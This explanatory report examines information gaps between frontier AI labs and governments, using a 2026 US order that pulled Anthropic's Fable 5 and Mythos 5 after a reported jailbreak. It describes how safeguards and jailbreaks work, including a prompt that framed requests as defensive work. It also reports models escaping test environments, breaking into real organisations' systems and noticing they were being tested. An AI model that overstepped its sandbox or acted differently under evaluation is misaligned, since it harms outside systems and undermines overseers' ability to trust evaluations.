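# How information gaps between frontier AI labs and governments shape crisis decisions

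## What do frontier labs know that governments do not?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They often test and use a new model for weeks or months before anyone outside can examine it, so they know far more about it than the governments that may have to restrict it, permit it or respond when something goes wrong. An information gap exists when either a lab or a government knows something relevant to a decision that the other does not. Such gaps matter most when officials have only hours or days to act. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release, while the company and the administration still disagreed about how serious a reported flaw was.

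### Frontier models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, but this definition sets no exact threshold. Some governments have set one using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act places extra duties on models above 10²⁵ operations, and the US AI Diffusion Framework used a threshold of 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 relies instead on tests of a model's cyberattack and defence capabilities.

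Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop users from getting harmful help from a model. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, separate AI systems that check traffic and block what looks harmful. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two steps. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A second language model then checks anything suspicious, and its result is combined with the probe's to determine whether to block the request. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead.

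Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions triggered a fallback.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Definitions of "universal" vary. Anthropic's testers would count a jailbreak that opened up most or all cyber tasks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also applies the word to prompts that work across unrelated subjects. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a block of text that users of the early ChatGPT could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also has a category of minor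 jailbreaks, which unlock only behaviour that the company blocked as a safety margin and never thought very dangerous. An official who hears that someone has "jailbroken" a model could be hearing about any of these.

The distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks matters especially for Fable 5 because it is the same model as Mythos 5, with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the full set of safeguards. It lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5, which went to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software. In one test of the capability those safeguards block, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 known crashes in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, and asked for a working exploit (code that turns the flaw into an attack). Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in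 8.8%. A universal cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore give its user something close to Mythos 5, while a narrow one might provide no more than Opus 4.8 already does.

### Where the gaps lie

Most obviously, labs know more than governments about what their models can do. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs outscored all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility, and the graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools. Six pairs is a small sample, but no official could have learned this by trying the public product, Fable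 5, which passes most biology questions to Opus 4.8. To find it out independently, a government would have needed the unrestricted model and willing biologists.

Findings about how well the safeguards hold depend a good deal on who attacks them. A public contest that offered rewards for jailbreaks drew about 100,000 attempts and roughly 1,000 hours of effort against a close copy of Fable 5's safeguards running on Opus 4.8. Contestants found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), testing the launch version of the safeguards, needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes push the model through several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably through a whole one. The results conflict less than they seem to, because contestants could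 not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, and UK AISI called its own findings interim. Anthropic published both sets of results, but a government that had heard only about the contest would have overestimated the safeguards.

Officials may also be unaware that a model exists. Staff at Anthropic began using Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, on 24 February 2026, about six weeks before the company announced it. In testing, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic briefed senior US officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before the limited release, the Miami Herald reported, but the company decided when to brief them and what to tell them.

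Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that this dependence is built into current rules. A model that only employees use produces none of the user complaints, outside research or press coverage that a public product does. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, whose makers must submit trial protocols before testing. Laws in California and New York cover internal use, but they require summaries of the risks, not the underlying test data, and neither law provides an independent way to check what a company reports.

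In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) ask for specific information that regulators would want, such as the share of computing power that goes to internal models, how long those models run without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also take seriously the companies' reasons for withholding it. Rivals could infer research strategy from the computing figures, and might speed up if they learned of a large shift towards internal use. Charnock and colleagues think confidential reports to regulators would address most of these concerns, but keeping the reports from competitors would not ease companies' remaining worry that a regulator may dislike what it reads.

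Labs can also know about past incidents that governments do not. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into the real systems of three organisations. The evidence was in transcripts that only Anthropic and its testing partners could read.

The information gap that most shaped the argument in June 2026 was how a finding compares with what other models can already do. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to demonstrate an exploit. Finding out whether a cheaper, freely available model would have produced the same thing requires running the task on other models. Anthropic did this in the following weeks and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the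 Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so a government laboratory with access to them could repeat the comparison.

### Facts that nobody has yet

Disclosure rules can close an information gap only when the lab already knows the fact in question. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July show how easily a company can miss facts about itself. It searched its transcripts only after OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its own models had escaped a test environment. The search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six of them, according to company figures quoted by Willison (2026), who also notes that the earliest incident dated from April. The record of that incident had existed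 for about three months before anyone recognised what it contained. In May, the government would have learned nothing about it from a duty to report known incidents, but a duty to search the logs might have revealed it.

Other facts are unknown even to the labs. In the document it published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that late in testing it had found oversights that risked making it underestimate the model's capabilities, and added: "We are not confident that we have identified all issues along these lines." Mythos 5 remarked more often than earlier models that it was probably being tested, so it may behave differently in use. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had undermined its overall conclusions, but that is a judgement rather than a measurement.

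The same is true of jailbreaks. Testers can prove that a universal jailbreak exists by finding one, but no number of failed attempts proves that there is none. Anthropic acknowledged this, and said only that it expected the defences to hold "for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". On such questions, even a fully candid lab could give officials only its best estimate and its reasons for doubt, and a firmer answer would require more testing.

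### What governments know that labs do not

Governments also know things that labs do not. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models are "covered frontier models", to which the order's voluntary arrangements for early government access apply. Agencies will share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab could learn that its model is covered without learning the threshold or which result led to that decision.

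Governments also have intelligence about adversaries that companies mostly lack. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's unrestricted biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. The company added that it did not currently believe such states were prioritising the attempt. An intelligence service is better placed than a software company to judge whether that is right, and the answer would affect how much security the model needs.

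Labs also see little of how governments use their products. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes it harder to test models under realistic government conditions, and therefore to catch behaviour that an outsider has planted by tampering with training data. In the June dispute, each side asked the other to accept something it could not fully inspect. CNAS reported that Anthropic described the jailbreak as resting on "verbal evidence", while the administration attributed it to a "highly credible trusted partner".

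### The public bodies involved

Six public bodies recur in these events.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests frontier models for the US government and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security weaknesses, as NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) recounts.
- The US Commerce Department houses CAISI and also administers export controls, the legal power behind the June restrictions.
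- The National Security Agency (NSA) assesses the cyber capabilities of AI models for the US government.
- The US Treasury Department has the task, under the June order, of setting up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws.
- UK AISI, a British government body, tests both the capabilities of frontier models and the strength of their safeguards.
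- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the duties that the AI Act places on makers of general-purpose models.

### When a decision becomes a crisis decision

All of these bodies can find things out, but it takes them time. UK AISI was still attacking Fable 5's safeguards when the model went on sale. Anthropic finished searching its old test runs nine days after the OpenAI announcement that prompted the search. Anthropic also took about two weeks to review the Amazon finding with the government and Amazon.

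A crisis decision is one that officials must make before they can finish investigating in the normal way, however grave the matter is. A ministry that spends a year on rules for biological research models may be dealing with a much larger danger than the one in the Amazon report, but it can commission tests, wait for the results and ask for more. Officials who have just heard that a model on public sale may be helping attackers cannot wait like this, because the model stays available during testing. They must decide whether to leave it online for those two weeks using only what they know on the first day.

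## How does missing information change an urgent decision?

An official who hears that a model on public sale may be dangerous can leave it up, order its withdrawal, or test the claim before deciding. The right choice depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm it would do, what would be lost by withdrawing the model, and how long the test takes. In the first hours, officials' estimate of that likelihood depends heavily on what the lab and other informants tell them.

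### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a real danger would do 100 units of harm if the model stayed available. The units are arbitrary and could combine money, injuries and damaged computer systems. Withdrawing the model does 20 units of harm whether or not the danger is real, because customers lose a product they use. A test takes 12 hours, and a real danger does 10 units of harm while the test runs.

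The official can compare the options by their expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, leaving the model up has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, while withdrawing it has a certain loss of 20. The official could also first run a test that is never wrong. If the danger is not real, the model stays up and nothing is lost. If it is real, the official loses 10 during the test and another 20 on the withdrawal that follows, so the expected loss of testing first is 0.3 × (10 + 20) = 9. Testing first is the best choice, with less than half the expected loss of withdrawing the model immediately.

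At a 90% chance of danger, the same calculation gives 90, 20 and 27, and immediate withdrawal is the best option. The test would almost certainly confirm what the official already believes, and harm would mount in the meantime.

| Chance that the danger is real | Leave up | Withdraw at once | Perfect test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| 30% | 30 | 20 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 15 |
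| 70% | 70 | 20 | 21 |
| 90% | 90 | 20 | 27 |

Immediate withdrawal becomes the better choice above a probability of about 67%, where the expected loss from testing reaches 20. Without a test, the official would compare only the first two options and withdraw the model at any probability above 20%. A quick, reliable test therefore more than triples the probability needed to justify withdrawing a model immediately.

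### What a test is worth

Decision theorists value information by how much it lowers the expected loss. At 30%, the best choice without a test is withdrawal, which has an expected loss of 20. The perfect test lowers the expected loss to 9, so it is worth 11.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose that this one catches 90% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 20% of harmless cases. There are then four possible outcomes:

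- The danger is real and the test finds it (27% of the time), for a loss of 30.
- The danger is real and the test misses it (3%), for the full loss of 100.
- There is no danger but the test raises an alarm (14%), for a loss of 20.
- There is no danger and the test clears the model (56%), for no loss.

Together these give an expected loss of 13.9. Testing first is still better than withdrawing at once, but it now reduces the expected loss by only 6.1, and immediate withdrawal becomes the better choice at about 48% instead of 67%.

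Delay can make a test worthless. If harm keeps growing by 10 units every 12 hours, a perfect test is worth waiting for only if it finishes within 56 hours when the chance of danger is 30%, or within 24 hours when it is 50%. In this example, a real danger would do all its harm in five days, long before the end of a two-week review like the one that followed the Amazon finding.

A slow test can still help an official decide whether to restore a model that is already down. A fourth option, then, is to suspend the model, test it, and restore it if the result is clean. If a 12-hour suspension causes a loss of only 2 when the model returns, the expected loss at a 30% chance of danger is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4, slightly lower than for testing with the model still up.

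Suspending a model may do more harm than assumed above, and the harm is not only commercial. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how to release AI models, argues that as AI makes software flaws easy to find, defenders keep a head start only while they have a newer model than their attackers. Taking a model away from defenders shrinks that lead. If withdrawal caused a loss of 40 instead of 20, an official with a perfect 12-hour test should withdraw the model before testing only if the chance of danger exceeded 80%.

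### How distrust can change the decision

Suppose two officials have the same technical evidence, including an outside report that has raised their estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous to 70%. The lab then tells them both that the problem is minor. One official thinks the lab would say this in 90% of harmless cases but only 30% of dangerous ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, lowers her estimate to about 44%, and she orders a test. Her colleague thinks the lab would say this whether or not the model was dangerous, so his estimate stays at 70% and he withdraws the model.

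Distrust can also raise the estimate an official starts from. Someone who considers a company careless might begin at 70% where a colleague begins at 30%, before either has seen any prompts or test results. That difference alone is enough to change the decision from "test first" to "withdraw now". The higher estimate may be reasonable, since a company's record is some guide to the quality of its safeguards. But officials cannot tell from the record whether this particular flaw is dangerous, and an outsider who sees only the withdrawal order cannot tell whether it was based on a test result or on an opinion of the company's managers.

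### Why a lab's assurance counts for little

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from those of the person acting on the message. In the model's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth.

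Suppose, for example, that the seriousness of a flaw runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Officials want their response to match the seriousness, while the lab always prefers a response 10 points milder. If officials believed exact figures, a lab with a flaw of 60 would report 50. Officials would learn to add 10, the lab would lower its figure further, and officials would soon be unable to learn anything from the figures.

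A cruder vocabulary can be stable. Suppose the lab calls anything below 70 "minor" and anything above it "serious", and officials respond at the middle of each range, 35 or 85. For a flaw of exactly 70, the lab wants a response of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong word. It prefers to say "minor" below 70 and "serious" above. With this much bias no finer vocabulary is stable, and with a bias of 25 points or more the lab's words carry no information. Even though the lab uses its words consistently, "minor" covers everything from a trivial flaw to a fairly grave one.

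How much officials can learn from a lab depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that the listener can learn everything the speaker knows if their interests are identical, but learns nothing if they are directly opposed. Labs and governments fall somewhere between, because both want to avoid a catastrophe but the lab bears much more of the commercial cost of a withdrawal.

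*The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic argued that the reported flaw was minor and that rival models such as GPT-5.5 shared it. Officials could not quickly check whether the flaw was minor, so they had reason to discount that claim even if it was correct. The claim about GPT-5.5 was more credible because officials could repeat the comparison themselves.

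Some assurances deserve more weight than the simple model gives them, because a false statement may carry legal penalties and a lab that expects to deal with the same officials for years has a reputation to protect. The discount also applies to accusers, since a competitor, or an agency that wants more authority over AI, may gain from exaggerating a flaw.

### When silence is bad news

A lab can avoid the discount by producing evidence that officials can check. Two papers from 1981 explain why it might do so voluntarily. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considers a seller who can keep quiet but cannot lie, because buyers can verify any claim at no cost. His example is a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven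 would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. A seller who understands how buyers will reason discloses the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for any interested party who tries to influence a decision-maker. One of his examples is a firm and its regulator. The regulator's best policy is what he calls "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that the firm withholds information only when it is very unfavourable. The firm's best response is then to disclose everything.

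In AI, this reasoning is strongest for evidence like the transcript of an alleged jailbreak. If the lab refuses to share the transcript, and officials know that it has it and could send it securely within minutes, they have good reason to suspect that the transcript looks bad.

The argument depends on several conditions, which *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews. One is that sellers know the quality of their own products. Labs often do not, as the late discovery of Anthropic's test break-ins showed. Officials may be unable to tell whether a lab is hiding a result or has not yet run the test.

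If a lab announces reassuring test results but withholds bad ones, its silence becomes stronger evidence of danger over time, because the lab is more likely to have run the test. Suppose the chance of danger is initially 30%. In the first hour, when there is only a 10% chance that the lab has run the test, silence raises the estimate to just 32%. Silence raises it to 46% when there is a 50% chance that the test has been run, and to 90% when there is a 95% chance. An official would therefore be wrong to treat silence on the first evening as an admission of a bad result, but may be right to do so after two weeks.

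Disclosure can also harm a lab. Charnock and colleagues, for example, worry that computing figures would reveal a lab's research strategy to rivals. The evidence itself may be hard to explain. Grossman imagines a doctor who could prove his contribution to the study of ulcers only by giving the patient four years of medical training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that regulators face a similar problem because some of what developers know is tacit, and may be hard to convey even under a legal duty to share it. A lab's researchers may have good reasons to think a flaw is harmless but be unable to explain them to a minister in an hour.

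The effect of legal risk on disclosure is harder to predict. *The Risks of Disclosure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) reports research on shareholder lawsuits, which found that US companies that disclosed more later faced higher litigation costs after a 1995 reform of securities suits. A lawyer's advice to say nothing may therefore reflect the risk of being sued more than the danger of the product. But legal risk can also encourage disclosure. In an economic model by Schantl and Wagenhofer (2023), lower litigation risk leads firms to disclose less of their very bad news and more of their mildly bad news. If labs behave similarly, legal risk would tend to discourage them from disclosing moderate flaws and push them to disclose the most serious ones. Neither work studied AI companies or confidential reports to a government, so the findings are a reason for caution rather than a rule officials can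 apply.

Requiring disclosure does not remove all these difficulties. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that a company required to reveal whatever it finds may investigate less. A drug maker, for example, might limit its studies of side effects. Requiring companies to investigate as well as report would reduce that temptation.

A lab can mislead a hurried audience with real evidence by choosing what to show. Milgrom analyses a decision-maker who has time to absorb only some of the facts, and finds an equilibrium in which a party with a stake in the decision always presents the facts most favourable to it. If a lab has 20 test results and a briefing has room for five, officials should expect the best five and assume that the other 15 are no better than the worst of those. They would learn more by choosing the five themselves.

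An outside reviewer can help when the evidence is too sensitive or too technical for a briefing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advocates rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety claims, based on secure access to non-public information. An official who already had such a review would start from a better-informed estimate when a warning arrived. But the reviewer's incentives also matter. Dranove and Jin note that bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and may receive generous ratings as a result.

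### When two reports are really one

Officials in a hurry often look for a second source. How much it adds depends on whether it has separate evidence.

Suppose an official begins with a 20% estimate of danger, and each source is four times as likely to raise an alarm when the danger is real as when it is not. One alarm raises the estimate to 50%. A second alarm, based on a separate investigation, raises it to 80%. This is above the 67% threshold in the worked example, so the official withdraws the model. But if the second source has only repeated the first, the estimate should stay at 50% and the official should test the model instead.

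A second source who forwards a warning usually adds a little evidence, because they chose to pass it on and may have checked parts of it. If that person is only 1.2 times as likely to endorse a true warning as a false one, the estimated chance that the warning is true rises from 50% to about 55%, so the official should still test it.

Amazon's finding reached Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026). An official who heard about it from both Amazon and the Treasury would still have had only one source, and the value of any NSA check depended on whether the agency ran its own tests or only read Amazon's. Even rerunning Amazon's prompts could confirm only that the model produced the output, not that the output would help a real attacker.

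Several reassurances can also rest on a single source. A lab executive, a cloud partner and an outside expert may all tell officials that a model's safeguards are strong when all three are relying on the same company test report. Asking each of them "how do you know?" takes a few minutes and can reveal the shared source before officials count their agreement as three pieces of evidence.

### What the example leaves out

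The worked example treats all harm as a quantity that officials can weigh against the cost of withdrawal. That assumption is harder to defend when the harm is irreversible. If the total harm rises from 100 to 1,000 and the harm during the test stays at 10, the threshold with a perfect test remains 67%, because the test catches every real danger before most of the harm occurs. But the imperfect test becomes useless at a 30% starting estimate. Even a clean result leaves a 5% chance of danger, with an expected further loss of about 50, so the official would withdraw the model whatever the test showed. For the gravest risks, a fairly good test may not justify keeping a model available.

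Politics changes how officials weigh these losses. A minister may expect heavy blame for a disaster but little for an unnecessary withdrawal, where the loss falls mostly on the company and its customers. If the minister counts only a quarter of that loss, 5 units instead of 20, the threshold for withdrawing without a perfect test falls from 67% to 33%. A minister who has promised to support the industry may instead set the threshold too high.

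The best option by this calculation may not be legally available. The June directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Siddiqui reported, but to comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. An official considering a partial restriction may in effect be choosing a complete one.

Nobody can look up the probability that a new flaw in a new model is dangerous, but officials can still ask whether the decision depends on the exact figure. If they can say only that the probability is between 20% and 60%, a perfect 12-hour test is the best choice throughout that range. If the range is 40% to 90%, the best choice depends on where in the range the probability lies, and common rules for deciding without probabilities disagree. A rule that minimises the worst possible loss favours withdrawal, because the loss is at most 20 for withdrawal and 30 for testing. A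 rule that minimises the largest possible regret, the gap between the actual loss and the lowest loss achievable with hindsight, favours testing, because the regret is at most 10 for testing and 20 for withdrawal.

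## What happened when the US government forced Fable 5 offline?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It withdrew both on the night of Friday 12 June, under a Commerce Department order that followed a warning from Amazon the day before. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. These dates are undisputed, but the two sides disagree about much of what happened between them.

Most of the published detail comes from anonymous sources, including administration officials and people close to Anthropic or Amazon, all of whom had a side to defend. The better evidence is the letter imposing the order (which Bloomberg saw), what Anthropic itself published, and what a Commerce official later told Congress.

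### What the government knew before the release

Officials knew the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government several times of the planned date and the government had not objected. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. That total does not show how many of the hours were the government's or which officials saw the results.

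Anthropic had also warned at launch that some jailbreaks would get through. It had planned for narrow ones, and had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate them and shut down attacks. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official also said the company knew a jailbreak could happen, but counted its decision to release the model anyway as one of several mistakes.

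Some officials may have wanted controls before Amazon found anything. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, amid a dispute over which organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company, had access to Mythos. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* takes the Post's story to mean that the order was ready and Amazon's finding was the final trigger. Gizmodo also notes that the Post relied on anonymous sources and belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman. If those sources are right, at least one agency would have needed little further evidence on 11 June to support an order.

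### How Amazon's finding reached the Treasury

In the days after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers testing the model found a way to get cybersecurity help that its safeguards should have blocked. Broadly, they asked for what looked like routine defensive work on software. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, so Anthropic seems to have heard about the finding first-hand and before the government did.

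The government heard about it from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. On Thursday 11 June, he was on a scheduled call with White House officials about an unrelated subject, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. He mentioned the finding, and the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could threaten banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak but also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all labs' frontier models.

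In other accounts, the contact looks less accidental. Axios describes Amazon calling officials on Thursday night to share an urgent report. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report in which a source familiar with Amazon's discussions said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

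If officials asked for the test, they could have specified what they wanted to see, such as the full prompts or a comparison with other models. If the subject came up in passing, Bessent first heard a spoken summary from an executive, and any written evidence came later.

Jassy's warning was more credible than most because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the government reacted badly. Officials have reason to discount warnings from people who risk nothing by giving them. This argument is weaker if Jassy did not foresee the result, and Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected his remarks to lead to export controls.

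The description of the finding also changed as it passed through the government. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. On the Friday, an administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). This was not exactly false, since the two are the same model, but only Mythos 5 lacked the cyber safeguards. An official who heard this claim could easily have pictured Mythos's full capabilities in the hands of the public, whereas Amazon had documented several vulnerabilities and one demonstration of an exploit.

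At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them or report what they had found. Anthropic believed the government had received one potential jailbreak. If that is correct, the other companies were endorsing Amazon's finding or expressing a general worry, and their calls added to the number of warnings but gave officials no new technical evidence.

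### What the NSA and other agencies checked

It is unclear how much of this the government tested itself before acting. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, a US official says the government ran its own tests once it became apparent that the issue needed attention. Axios does not report which agency ran them or whether they were finished before the letter went out on Friday evening. According to Fortune's summary of the Post's reporting, the NSA argued for controls before the release, and Axios reports that it judged Anthropic's repairs afterwards. Neither article describes an NSA test of Amazon's prompts on 11 or 12 June. If the government's tests came before the order, the order rested partly on its own evidence; otherwise, it rested on Amazon's report and on what officials already thought of Anthropic and its models.

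TechSpot, citing The Economist, wrote that Senator Mark Warner had disclosed remarks about Mythos by General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The model had reportedly broken into classified NSA systems in hours rather than weeks. This would help explain why officials feared the unrestricted model, but it has no bearing on whether Amazon's technique gave a user of Fable 5 anything like those capabilities, which was the point Anthropic disputed.

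### The calls on Friday 12 June

On Friday, Amodei had a series of tense calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others, according to a Politico account summarised in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Amodei argued that the flaw was narrow and left the safeguards as a whole intact. Nolan cites Politico as reporting that Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision.

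David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, gave the administration's version under his own name in a post on X the next day. According to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), Sacks wrote that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as no serious risk and refused to fix it, and that the administration had then reluctantly issued the controls. Anthropic's side gave a different version of that day and of what came before it.

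| Point in dispute | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Officials talked with the company for hours, starting early on Friday (unnamed official, Axios) | The government called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down (unnamed source, Axios) |
| Willingness to act | Amodei refused to fix the flaw (Sacks, reported by Albergotti) | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue (unnamed source, Axios) |
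| Evidence | Officials felt that they had "proof" (Politico, summarised by IAPP) | The government gave only "verbal evidence" of a narrow flaw (Anthropic, on the record) |
| Permission to release | Anthropic failed to "honor" the June 2 executive order (unnamed officials, Axios) | The government gave "explicit approval" (Anthropic, reported by Axios) |

The two versions of the timetable could both be partly true. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 pm would have run out at 2:30 pm, and the letter arrived almost three hours after that. The officials could have experienced the afternoon's calls as hours of pleading, while Anthropic experienced them as negotiation under an ultimatum. That would not explain the official's claim that talks began early in the day. But the source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan specifically that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered the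 export of Fable a national security threat. Officials might have discussed the jailbreak in the morning without using those words. Or one of the sources may be wrong. A list of the calls, with times and participants, would settle the question.

The argument over whether Anthropic refused is partly about what officials asked for. Sacks wrote that they wanted Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Amodei did not withdraw it voluntarily, since the company's statement that night still argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason for a recall. It is much less clear whether he also declined to fix the flaw. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real.

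Anthropic probably could not have finished a careful repair that afternoon. The new classifier that eventually blocked the technique came from work done over the following two weeks. If the deadline really was 90 minutes, the choice between fixing and withdrawing was in practice a demand to withdraw. Anthropic might have added a cruder block sooner, but none of these accounts mentions anyone proposing one.

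Anthropic could also have taken a middle course by pausing access voluntarily. Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". A voluntary pause would have resembled suspending a model, testing it and restoring it if the result was clean, which can be the best choice when a short interruption does little harm. Anthropic did not think the harm would be small, and it believed the flaw was harmless, so it had reason to see even a pause as a bad precedent. A senior official quoted in the Fox Business article *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) was harsher, attributing the order to the company's reaction to the concerns and saying that it had damaged the government's trust.

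"Proof" and "verbal evidence" may well describe the same finding. Axios reports that Amazon shared a written report with officials. By Friday night Anthropic had also reviewed a report, which it believed was the basis of the order, but it said the government had presented its case only verbally. Anthropic therefore could not be certain that it was responding to the report officials had in mind.

If it was the same report, the two sides disagreed about what it proved. Amodei and his colleagues argued in the calls that other models could do the same, and officials replied that the bypass had unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask, and that the government's response was far out of proportion to what they had found. Her view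 carries some weight because she had seen the report, although Anthropic chose her.

Officials may also have had a reason that they kept from the company. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If both statements are true, Amodei spent Friday arguing about the severity of a flaw with officials who were also worried about Chinese access, and nothing he said about Amazon's prompts could have eased that worry. But the claim about Chinese access comes from one unnamed person, and Albergotti could not establish which organisation had gained access, how it had done so or how the White House had found out.

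The dispute over permission is harder to resolve because there are two versions of the claim on Anthropic's side. In one Axios report, the company had "explicit approval" to deploy Fable. In another, a source close to the company said only that the government had been told and did not object. Axios does not identify who gave the approval or what form it took. Anthropic might have taken a favourable comment from a testing body as approval when the White House did not. The executive order does little to settle the dispute because it is voluntary and explicitly avoids a licensing regime, as Axios noted on the day of the shutdown. Anthropic needed no permission under it, so officials who accused the company of failing to honour the order were presumably complaining about a lack of cooperation, not a breach of law.

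### The letter and its legal basis

A US official told Axios that Lutnick called Amodei on Friday at President Trump's direction. Lutnick said Anthropic had to resolve the issue fast and that a letter imposing export controls was coming. Anthropic recorded receiving the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time.

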